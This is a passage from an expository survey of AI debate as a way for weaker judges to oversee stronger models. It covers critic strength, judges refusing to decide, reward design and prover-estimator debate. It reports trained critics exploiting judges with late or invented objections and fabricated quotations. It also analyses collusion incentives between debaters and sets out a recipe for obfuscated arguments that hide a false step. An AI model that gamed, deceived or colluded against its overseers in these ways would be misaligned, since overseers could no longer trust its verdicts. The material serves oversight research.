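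Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment of similar design, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), apparently to leave room for improvement. The critic always spoke last. In one version it spoke twice, and it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its closing statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving, probably because a correct solution was still its best chance of winning. An increase in the solver's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are sound.

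### How strong the critic has to be

A critic may not need to match the solver to be useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. The critic was free to agree with the solver. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

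In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. So the critic's advantage over the judge predicted success. This gives some hope for a company that uses a cheap critic, provided that the critic is still clearly better than the judge. But five pairs is a small sample, and the study did not test a critic weaker than the solver, because one model played both roles in each pair.

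Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closer to Kovařík and Carey's model by varying the two sides' budgets separately. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, the group collected 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated the results if each side made a given number of attempts and submitted the one that a weaker judge scored highest. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this, but letting the critic choose among ten attempts instead of one made no reliable difference.

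This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than having none. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The most likely explanation is that choosing among 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than training does, because a solver in training has time to learn what that critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers themselves suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit the weaker one.

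### Ways to even the contest

The simplest way to equalise the contestants is to use one model for both roles. The main limit, as Kenton's experiment shows, is that equal ability does not help if one role is easier to play. Sharing a model also complicates training, because learning one role can interfere with learning the other, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Separate models would avoid this interference but take up twice the memory, and one might become stronger than the other.

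When two debaters defend rival answers, they can argue each question twice, swapping sides in between. Khan and colleagues did this so that a debater who happened to get the easier answers would not receive an inflated rating. Swapping can also protect the judge if verdicts count only when they favour the same answer both times. If the truth advantage in the formula above is 200 points and the two debates are independent, these agreed verdicts are right 91% of the time, however unequal the debaters are.

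The gap reduces coverage, the share of cases that get a verdict. Equal debaters produce an agreed verdict on 63% of questions. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger debater usually wins whichever side it argues, and only 26% of questions get an agreed verdict. The 91% figure is optimistic, since a judge with a blind spot may well make the same mistake twice. A solver and a critic cannot swap sides, because the critic has no answer of its own to defend.

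Length limits stop a debater from winning by volume, which is why Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument. But an equal allowance is fair only if both sides have the same amount to explain, and often they don't. Kovařík and Carey describe plausible-sounding objections that take one turn to raise but several to answer. A debater who keeps raising them can use up the judge's patience before the honest side has made its case.

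An extra round lets the solver answer the critic's objections, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. Critics began to invent quotations, and this judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy almost back to what it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so it's not obvious why they helped.

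Elasky and colleagues found that, outside training, rebuttals made no measurable difference once the judge had read the critic's opening statement. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and logic but lowered it on formal proofs. An extra round is probably worth adding mainly when the judge is too weak to check the critique itself.

Developers could also give the weaker debater a larger computing budget, which reverses Kovařík and Carey's model. More attempts do make a debater more persuasive, but in the tournament by Khan and colleagues the choice of underlying model mattered more than the extra effort. (Some theorems about debate also require the two sides' computing efforts to be comparable.)

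It is also hard to know when the budgets are right. Adjusting them until a solver and a critic each win half the time would be a mistake. If the solver is right on 75% of problems, a good judge should side with it 75% of the time, so a critic that won half its debates would be winning many that it should lose.

### Advantages that equal skill leaves in place

A question can be unfair to one debater even when both are equally skilled. Kovařík and Carey give an example in which a claim is true only if each of several facts holds, and the judge can take in only a limited number of facts. Suppose that a code change is safe only if twelve functions all work, which they do, and that the honest debater has time to demonstrate ten. If the judge started out thinking each function equally likely to work or fail, then with two functions left it puts the chance that the change is safe at one in four.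 The dishonest debater only had to avoid discussing the functions. The honest debater needed more time, and more skill would not have helped.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, speaking second often helps a debater and never hurts. They propose using the effect of speaking order as a warning sign. If reversing the order shifts the judge's final belief by some amount, perfect debaters could settle on an answer that is wrong by at least half that amount. Developers can run this test without knowing the true answer, but a small shift does not prove that the judge is right.

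Debaters may also have an advantage when they argue for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides of every question, with a weaker model as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own stated view. Differences in general skill cannot explain this, because each model is compared with itself. The better arguments did not always win, since a separate model that compared individual arguments tended to rate those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

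The judge's own opinions may account for part of the result. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge favoured the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it. Language models probably share many moral views, so a debater arguing for what it believed may often have been arguing for what the judge already believed. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the study cannot show whether the advantage helps correct answers win.

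If debaters have an advantage when they defend what they believe, matching their skill will not remove it. Two copies of one model share the same beliefs, so when they defend opposite answers, one of them is usually arguing against its own view. The advantage helps the judge when the model is right, but it favors the false answer when the model is mistaken.

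## Refusing: letting a debate end undecided

Evenly matched debaters can still leave the judge without a sound basis for a verdict. The strongest reason for letting the judge refuse to decide is the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the fatal flaw even though both know the conclusion is false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics questions before lay judges. The research team had already changed the rules to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument in which almost every step was true. The honest debater, who defended the right answer, knew that some step had to be false but could only say that each had a small chance of being the false one.

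Their recipe for such an argument works roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that an honest debater might plausibly make this claim, and that it would support your answer.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
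5. Defend the claim in the same way, and keep going.

In the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Let *F* be a false statement and *A* a statement that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one of the claims is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether *A* is true.

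The debater then splits each claim again. To support *A*, it picks another uncertain statement *B* and claims both that *B* implies *A* and that, if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. This gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

A judge who checks 20 of these claims at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, finding no false claim among the 20 should raise its confidence that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.5%.

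Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a quick test that shows this and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one step of the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to know which.

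They don't expect this example to fool a real judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and another who says a flaw is likely. The steps the judge checks are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the dishonest one.

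Length doesn't distinguish the dishonest argument from an honest one either. The researchers began writing out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. A reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and a debater can't easily justify that kind of intuition to a judge.

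Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness as a computational imbalance, in which the dishonest debater needs little computation while the honest one has to solve an intractable problem to win. In the dispute over the code change, the coder's forty steps of reasoning about timing might be honest or obfuscated. A judge that has to pick a winner can only guess. If its guesses tend to favour the more impressive argument, training will teach the coder to write more arguments like it.

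### Debates that may end undecided

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University designed a version of debate that allows for such cases. Anthropic's progress update from that year quotes their draft, which lists "graceful failures" among its main features, meaning that a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The debaters argue in free text, and the judge considers the whole exchange instead of a single disputed point. Judges train extensively on questions with known answers.

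Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, says the judge may stay at 50–50 even when one debater has argued better and answered every objection, if that debater hasn't given a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer. Bowman accepts that many debates will go undecided as long as the verdicts judges do give are right. The judge's confidence sets the reward, so if the judge is 75% confident in one debater's answer, that debater gets a small reward and the other a small penalty.

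After the talk, a listener asked what would happen if both debaters were missing the right theory and so agreed on something dangerous. Bowman replied that the judge must check the evidence and the logic. A successful case would often be close to a proof, so the method would take a lot of work. If the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge, the question stays open. Bowman thus largely gives up Irving and colleagues' hope that a judge could trust a huge argument after seeing one path through it.

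### An experiment in which judges could stop unsure

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of this agenda with human judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants came from a university debate team. Some sessions were consultancies instead of debates, and in some sessions the language model GPT-4 argued instead of a person.

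The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, and then chose whether to continue. It could stop at any level of confidence, so ending at 50–50 amounted to a refusal. If *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times it asked for another round, its score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who stays at 50–50 scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3. This rewards judges for admitting doubt. If a judge is 60% sure and that confidence is accurate, reporting 60% scores −0.97 on average, while reporting 95% scores −1.77.

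| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Judge's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate between people was more accurate than consultancy with a person and about a third shorter. The scores are more relevant to refusal, because a judge who reported 50–50 at the outset and stopped would have scored −1, which is higher than the average in every setting except debate between people. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, and poor calibration explains much of the rest. A judge who was right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates and always reported 78% confidence would have averaged −0.76 before the penalty.

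Even in debates between people, judges were overconfident when they felt most sure. Verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, so leaving the other debates undecided would have raised accuracy by only four points. According to Bowman, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. These errors made up about two-fifths of all wrong verdicts, and a right to refuse would not have prevented them.

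In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in these cases, which would be a simpler and much less drastic remedy than leaving the question open.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. But in their debates a well-chosen quotation could often settle the matter, whereas the physics debaters had no source text to quote. The study therefore provides little evidence about how judges would use refusal when they need it most. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will report low confidence when an argument becomes too complex to follow. They suggest that, in the worst case, judges could side with a debater only when it has positively proved its answer. The judge would then lose useful evidence, because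 an opponent's failure to refute a claim would no longer count in the claim's favour.

### What refusal does to each side

Anthropic's experiments in the 2023 update required the judge to choose a side, mainly for simplicity. In the discussion of that update, its author explained that if the judge could refuse to choose, a dishonest debater could win only by escaping rebuttal and also satisfying the judge that its own case was sufficient.

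Suppose the honest debater makes the better case in 76% of debates, the figure for equal debaters with a truth advantage of 200 Elo points. Suppose too that the judge gives a verdict only if the better case is complete, and finds it complete in 60% of the debates where the honest case is better and 20% of those where the dishonest case is better. Then 46% of debates end in a correct verdict, 5% end in a wrong one, and the rest stay undecided. The share of verdicts that are correct rises from 76% to 90%.

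Accuracy improves only if dishonest cases look less complete than honest ones. If 60% of dishonest cases satisfied the judge, as honest ones do, accuracy would stay at 76% and the judge would give fewer verdicts. An obfuscated argument looks about as complete as an honest argument of the same length, so the judge can't refuse obfuscated arguments without also refusing many honest ones.

The update concedes that refusal makes the honest debater's job significantly harder, but accepts this to some degree because debate already assumes that the truth has an advantage. It also doubts that the option is necessary in low-stakes training, where average performance matters more than avoiding every bad verdict. This point is fair if an outmatched judge's errors are random, but weaker if they are systematic.

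A judge that can't weigh the arguments may also avoid refusing by choosing a better rule for picking the winner. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies rules under which the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one, so that no debate ends undecided. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or hurt productivity, but has time to check only a few historical cases. Two economists with opposite views each submit four cases that support their side. One side has 32 such cases to choose from and the other has eight, but the politician doesn't know which side has more.

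One of their methods is to announce a random ranking of all possible submissions in advance, then choose the economist whose submission ranks higher. An economist with 32 cases can put together 35,960 different sets of four, while one with eight cases can put together only 70. The better-supported side therefore has the highest-ranked set 99.8% of the time, even though the ranking has nothing to do with wages.

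This works because the politician can verify each case and the truth gives one side more arguments. In a dispute with obfuscated arguments, the judge can't verify the whole of either case, and the dishonest debater can use the recipe to produce plenty of plausible claims. Refusal is more useful there than in disputes where the judge can check what each side submits.

### What an undecided case should pay

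How refusals affect training depends on the reward for an undecided case. Suppose each party receives 1 for winning, 0 for losing and *v* for an undecided case. (If rewards run from −1 to 1 instead, a reward of zero corresponds to *v* = 0.5.) Let *q* be a party's chance of winning if the judge can follow the argument and reaches a verdict. The party can expect *q* from a clear debate and *v* from one so confusing that the judge refuses, so it does better by causing confusion whenever *v* is greater than *q*.

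If *v* is 0.5, whichever debater expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. In the example above, the dishonest debater wins 24% of clear debates, so successfully confusing the judge raises its expected reward from 0.24 to 0.5. The attempt can be worthwhile even if it often fails. If it works 40% of the time and otherwise cuts the chance of winning to 10%, the expected reward is 0.26, still above 0.24. A refusal would lower the honest debater's expected reward, so it has a reason to keep the debate clear, but it can't clear up an obfuscated argument.

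If *v* is 0, no party gains by confusing the judge, but correct answers that are hard to explain are at a disadvantage. Barnes and Christiano think such answers are common. They say experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can give a supporting argument that a layperson could check.

Suppose that a solver can respond to a hard question about the code in three ways, with these made-up results:

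| Solver's argument | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Average reward if *v* = 0 | Average reward if *v* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct but hard to explain | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wrong and obfuscated | 28% | 12% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Wrong but easy to follow | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.45 |

When the reward for an undecided case, *v*, is zero, the solver gets the most reward from the simple wrong answer, even though the judge rejects it half the time. When *v* exceeds 0.2, the correct answer brings a higher reward than the simple wrong one. But raising *v* helps the obfuscated argument just as much as the correct one, which looks almost the same to the judge, so the correct answer's lead over the obfuscated argument stays at 0.02 whatever *v* is.

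Giving each side half the reward when a debate ends undecided is close to what some developers already do without allowing refusal. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, each side received 0.5 when the judge's eight votes split evenly. Forcing a verdict by coin toss also gives each side 0.5 on average.

Refusal changes the incentives when the judge's guesses are biased. Suppose that a judge who is lost sides with the solver 80% of the time because the solver's argument looks more thorough. If the judge has to give a verdict, the solver earns 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76 from an obfuscated argument. If the judge may refuse and *v* is 0.5, the solver earns 0.58. Refusal lowers the solver's payoff in this way only if the judge notices that it is lost.

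The developer could also drop undecided cases from training, so that the parties receive no reward or penalty for them. The effect depends on the training method. Many methods compare each reward with an average and reinforce whatever did better, so dropping a case has the same effect as giving a reward equal to the average. If the average covers all questions and is about 0.5, a party that expects to lose gains by confusing the judge, just as it would if *v* were 0.5. If the method compares only attempts at the same question, the average is close to the party's chance of winning on that question, so confusing the judge brings little or no advantage.

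In either case, dropping undecided cases also changes which cases the parties train on. The solver in the table would get no feedback on 60% of its correct but difficult explanations, so it would have fewer chances to learn to make them clearer. Over time, most of its training would come from questions that the judge finds easy.

### Why paying both sides nothing may invite collusion

When the judge gives a verdict, the two debaters' rewards add up to 1. If both debaters get nothing when a debate ends undecided, their rewards add up to 0, so they share an interest in getting a verdict, whichever side it favors. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters gain a reason to cooperate once their rewards no longer add up to a constant, and they give a penalty for inconclusive debates as one example.

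Suppose that 60% of debates on a difficult subject end undecided when both sides try to win. If each side wins half of the rest, its average reward is 0.2. Now suppose the second speaker always concedes and the speaking order is random. Every debate then ends in a verdict and each side averages 0.5, but the verdicts depend on who spoke first and are no better than chance. Two copies of the same model might settle on this convention without discussing it, though they would have to discover it during training, which is not certain.

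A critic may also stop raising valid doubts without any collusion. Suppose it has found a good reason to doubt the solver's answer but can't prove the answer wrong. Raising the doubt might lead the judge to refuse, but the critic then gets no reward, just as if the solver had won. So training gives it no reason to raise doubts that would stop the judge from approving a bad answer.

Giving each side more than half creates the opposite problem. If *v* is 0.6, the two sides get 1.2 in total from an undecided case, so they do best by confusing the judge together. The scores in Michael and colleagues' experiment had a similar property. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to its answer. The two scores add up to −2 at 50–50, but to −3.5 at 90–10. If the judge would otherwise end up 90% sure of one side, a debater does better with a stalemate unless its own chance of winning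 is above 73%. The human debaters were competing for places on a leaderboard, which gave them little reason to cooperate. AI debaters trained on the same scores would have reason to aim for stalemates.

If both parties receive the same amount, the total stays constant only when *v* = 0.5. The developer can also keep it constant with an unequal split. For example, the critic could receive 1 and the solver 0 whenever the judge refuses, which penalizes only the solver for the judge's doubt.

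## Who loses when the judge cannot tell

Giving the critic everything when the judge is in doubt puts the burden of proof on the party that makes a claim. That party loses unless it can show that the claim is true, so every case ends in a decision. Courts rely on similar rules. Article 4 of the French Civil Code exposes a judge to prosecution for refusing to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. When the facts are unclear, the burden of proof lets the judge reach a decision. A lender who can't prove the loan, for example, doesn't get the money back.

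In AI debate, the burden of proof can easily fall on the wrong side. In earlier recursive debates, the critic has to pick one part of the coder's argument to dispute, so against an obfuscated argument it will probably pick a true part and lose. But if the burden is simply moved to the coder, the coder loses when its answer is correct but hard to explain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to counter obfuscated arguments. The protocol places the burden of proof on the party that answers the question, but lets that party meet it without proving every step.

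### How prover-estimator debate works

The prover answers a question and argues for the answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the code example, the coder would be the prover and the critic the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out these steps:

1. The prover answers the question, for instance by claiming that the change is safe. The estimator says how likely it is that the change is safe.
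2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each part, which may depend on whether the earlier parts hold.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the whole claim. If it differs from the estimator's first figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
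5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judges it directly. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the human's answer, and in which direction.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when the estimator agrees more with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in total, so the two have no shared interest in confusing the judge or in avoiding confusion.

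The estimator never has to say where the flaw is. If neither side can find it, the prover can't show that any of the estimates is wrong, so it earns nothing from them.

### Stability

The estimator could try to hide a large error about the whole claim by spreading it thinly over the parts. Whether this works depends on how quickly small errors add up. Let *z* be 1 if the whole claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *P* be the probability that the estimator's figures imply for it. Let *zᵢ* and *pᵢ* be the same quantities for part *i*. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

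|*pᵢ* − *zᵢ*| ≤ ε for every part *i* implies |*P* − *z*| ≤ ρε.

In words, an error of at most ε about each part leads to an error of at most ρ times ε about the whole.

Suppose a claim has five parts, all true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the claim needs all five parts, the doubts can add up to 50 percentage points, so ρ = 5. If any three parts are enough, the claim fails only when at least three parts fail together, so the doubts add up to at most 16.7 points and ρ = 5/3.

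The July 2026 version of the paper corrects its definition of stability. The original definition required the error about the whole claim to be smaller than the largest error about a part. No useful argument can meet that requirement if the error is measured in each part's overall probability, because an estimator can always put a probability of ε on all the parts failing together, which makes it wrong by ε about each part and about the whole. The corrected definition lets errors grow by at most a factor of ρ at each split.

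### The code example in numbers

Suppose the change is safe under heavy load and the coder says so. It offers five load tests as evidence, and sound results from any three would be enough. All five are sound. There is one split, and then a human checks one test.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one stage to the next. With ρ = 5/3, the opening reward is worth up to 1/ρ² = 0.36. The comparison between the critic's estimates has a weight of 1/ρ = 0.6, and the human's check has a weight of 1. The coder's average reward depends on the critic's estimates as follows:

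| Critic's estimates | Opening reward | Comparison of estimates | Human's check | Coder's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% for the claim and for each test | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 20% for the claim, 100% for each test | 0.072 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.552 |
| 20% for the claim, 52% for each test | 0.072 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.552 |

In the second row, the critic contradicts itself, and the coder gains 0.6 × 0.8 because it had said that 20% was too low. In the third row, the critic stays consistent by assuming that three of the tests fail together 80% of the time. This is the least damaging way to support its 20%, but it still puts each test at only 52%, and the human finds that the test is sound. The critic loses what the coder gains, so it does best by admitting that the change is safe.

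Now suppose the change is unsafe, but the coder says it is safe and gives an obfuscated argument with five steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, and neither the coder nor the critic knows which. The critic assigns a probability of 0% to the claim and 80% to each step, because it assumes that exactly one step fails. These probabilities are consistent, so the coder earns nothing before the human's check.

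The coder must then pick a step. If it says that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 in four cases out of five and loses 0.8 in the fifth, which averages to zero. Saying that 80% is too high also averages zero. If the coder had admitted that the change was unsafe, it would have earned 0.36 from the critic's first estimate alone.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that an honest prover can win, and soundness means that a dishonest prover can't. Let *V* be the prover's total reward and *d* the number of times the debate splits a claim.

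**Completeness.** If the prover knows the correct answer to every part and its argument is ρ-stable, it can guarantee itself an average reward of

E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. The growing rewards make this possible. A lying estimator has to contradict itself at some point or else meet the human's verdict, and each reward is large enough to make up for what the prover lost before.

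**Soundness.** For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that holds its average reward to

E[*V*] ≤ Pr(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be as small as the developer likes, at the cost of a larger estimator. Leaving η aside, a prover that answers correctly 70% of the time gets at most 70% of what an honest one can guarantee itself.

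Soundness doesn't require stability. A dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile and hard to check, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety.

Together, the two results show what training should lead to, provided the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator finds a good response to it. Suppose the prover lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and a stable argument on at most another 1%. If the margins are set to match, it will answer wrongly less than 5% of the time at equilibrium.

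These are averages over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge can tell who is right in a given debate. That limitation is acceptable in low-stakes training but not in high-stakes deployment.

### Why the estimator can keep up

The estimator can avoid losing to an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, as long as it gives estimates that the prover can't improve on.

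The proof uses indistinguishability to define when the estimator's probabilities are good enough. Suppose each part gets a random true or false label, drawn using those probabilities. The estimates are good enough if no test built from the prover's own abilities can tell these labels from the true ones with an advantage of more than some small δ, averaged over many questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to construct such estimates. They start by treating every combination of labels as equally likely. If some test can still tell the labels apart, they shift the probabilities in the direction the test indicates, then look for another test. With *q* parts, the number of shifts is at most proportional to 2^*q*/δ², however hard the parts are to settle. The estimator is this series of shifts, and each shift uses only what the prover can already do.

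The estimator's effort is therefore only loosely "comparable" to the prover's. It doesn't grow with the difficulty of finding the flaw, but going from five parts to ten multiplies the number of shifts by 32, so each split must have few parts. Deeper debates also take more effort, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks, so the margin η must shrink too.

A more serious limitation is that nobody can carry out the construction. Every shift requires a comparison with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The proof shows that a small estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

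The estimator must also have access to what the prover knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The protocol therefore still needs evenly matched debaters.

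### Correct arguments that lose

The critic can use the same estimates against a correct but fragile argument. Suppose the change is safe and the coder gives a five-step argument in which every step is true and necessary. The critic again gives the claim 0% and each step 80%. These figures are consistent, and the critic loses only 0.2 from the human's check. The coder ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.36, so the critic has gained by doubting a true claim.

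The developer could allow for such arguments by setting ρ to 5 instead of 5/3. Lying would no longer benefit the critic, because it would lose 0.2 by giving these estimates and only 0.04 by being honest. But the reward for honesty would quickly become negligible as debates got deeper. After ten levels of splitting, the guaranteed reward is about 1/276 when ρ = 5/3 and about 1/49,000,000 when ρ = 5.

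Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^*d*. For ten levels, ρ^*d* is about 165 in the first case and ten million in the second. The second figure is no better than the one for an older recursive debate in which the critic picks one of five parts at random each time.

In practice, the developer has to choose a limit on ρ, and a correct answer loses if the prover can support it only with arguments more fragile than the limit allows. Mathematical proofs are often fragile because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. The coder's forty steps of reasoning about timing would probably lose if all forty had to hold, so the coder would do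 better to run load tests.

It is unclear how often such evidence exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving said in 2025 that enough independent evidence for the basic claims could always make an argument stable, but the July 2026 version of their paper no longer includes that result. Independence is also hard to establish. Five load tests that all miss the same bug are no better than one, and the judge may not know that they share this weakness.

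Fragile arguments are a problem even without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, let a single prover persuade a judge who checks only a few of the human judgements on which a computation depends. Their main method requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of those judgements is wrong. If that fraction is 5%, a prover has to falsify more than 5% of the judgements to change the result, and a judge who checks 60 at random has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. The prover commits to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check, so it can't adjust them.

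When the result depends on every judgement, random checks don't help, because a single false answer is enough to make the result wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle all such cases efficiently. An opponent helps if it can point to the false answer, but it can't do that in an obfuscated argument.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way to accept fragile arguments is to make the prover write down every step, as in the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The judge checks only the one step that the opponent disputes, as in their later proof about how few bits a judge has to read. Here a human could check each step, and if the opponent disputes none of them, the prover's answer stands.

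This again requires the opponent to find the flaw, but the task is now manageable. Each step is small enough that an honest opponent can check them all with about as much effort as it took to write them. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing and the judge needs far less. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

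Human judges don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random. In its example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. The prover predicts that 75% of human raters would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent disputes this, raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

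Fragility also increases the number of judgements needed, which grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how much a small change in the raters' answers can affect the final result. For an argument of *T* steps in which errors add up, *K* can be as large as *T*, and the method then saves nothing. Even at *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Those constants make the proof work, but a practical version would have to use far fewer judgements.

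The other drawback is length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their later paper that, in the code example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Prover-estimator debate avoids this because the parties develop only the parts of the argument that the prover selects. A very capable AI may also reach correct answers for which there is no argument of reasonable length that a human could check, and the 2023 protocol can't handle those.

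### Evidence from training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first training experiment with prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human who judges the final claim.

The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% during training, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, the prover split its claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

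Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by standard training methods. They argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't show this. Models that can't split a claim sensibly don't meet the theorem's conditions, and today's models are far more capable. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the theory. Their advice to train the estimator on well-formed claims before it faces a learning prover seems sensible.

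### Does the protocol solve the obfuscation problem?

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the 2020 report on obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break arguments into parts, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed and said he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments.

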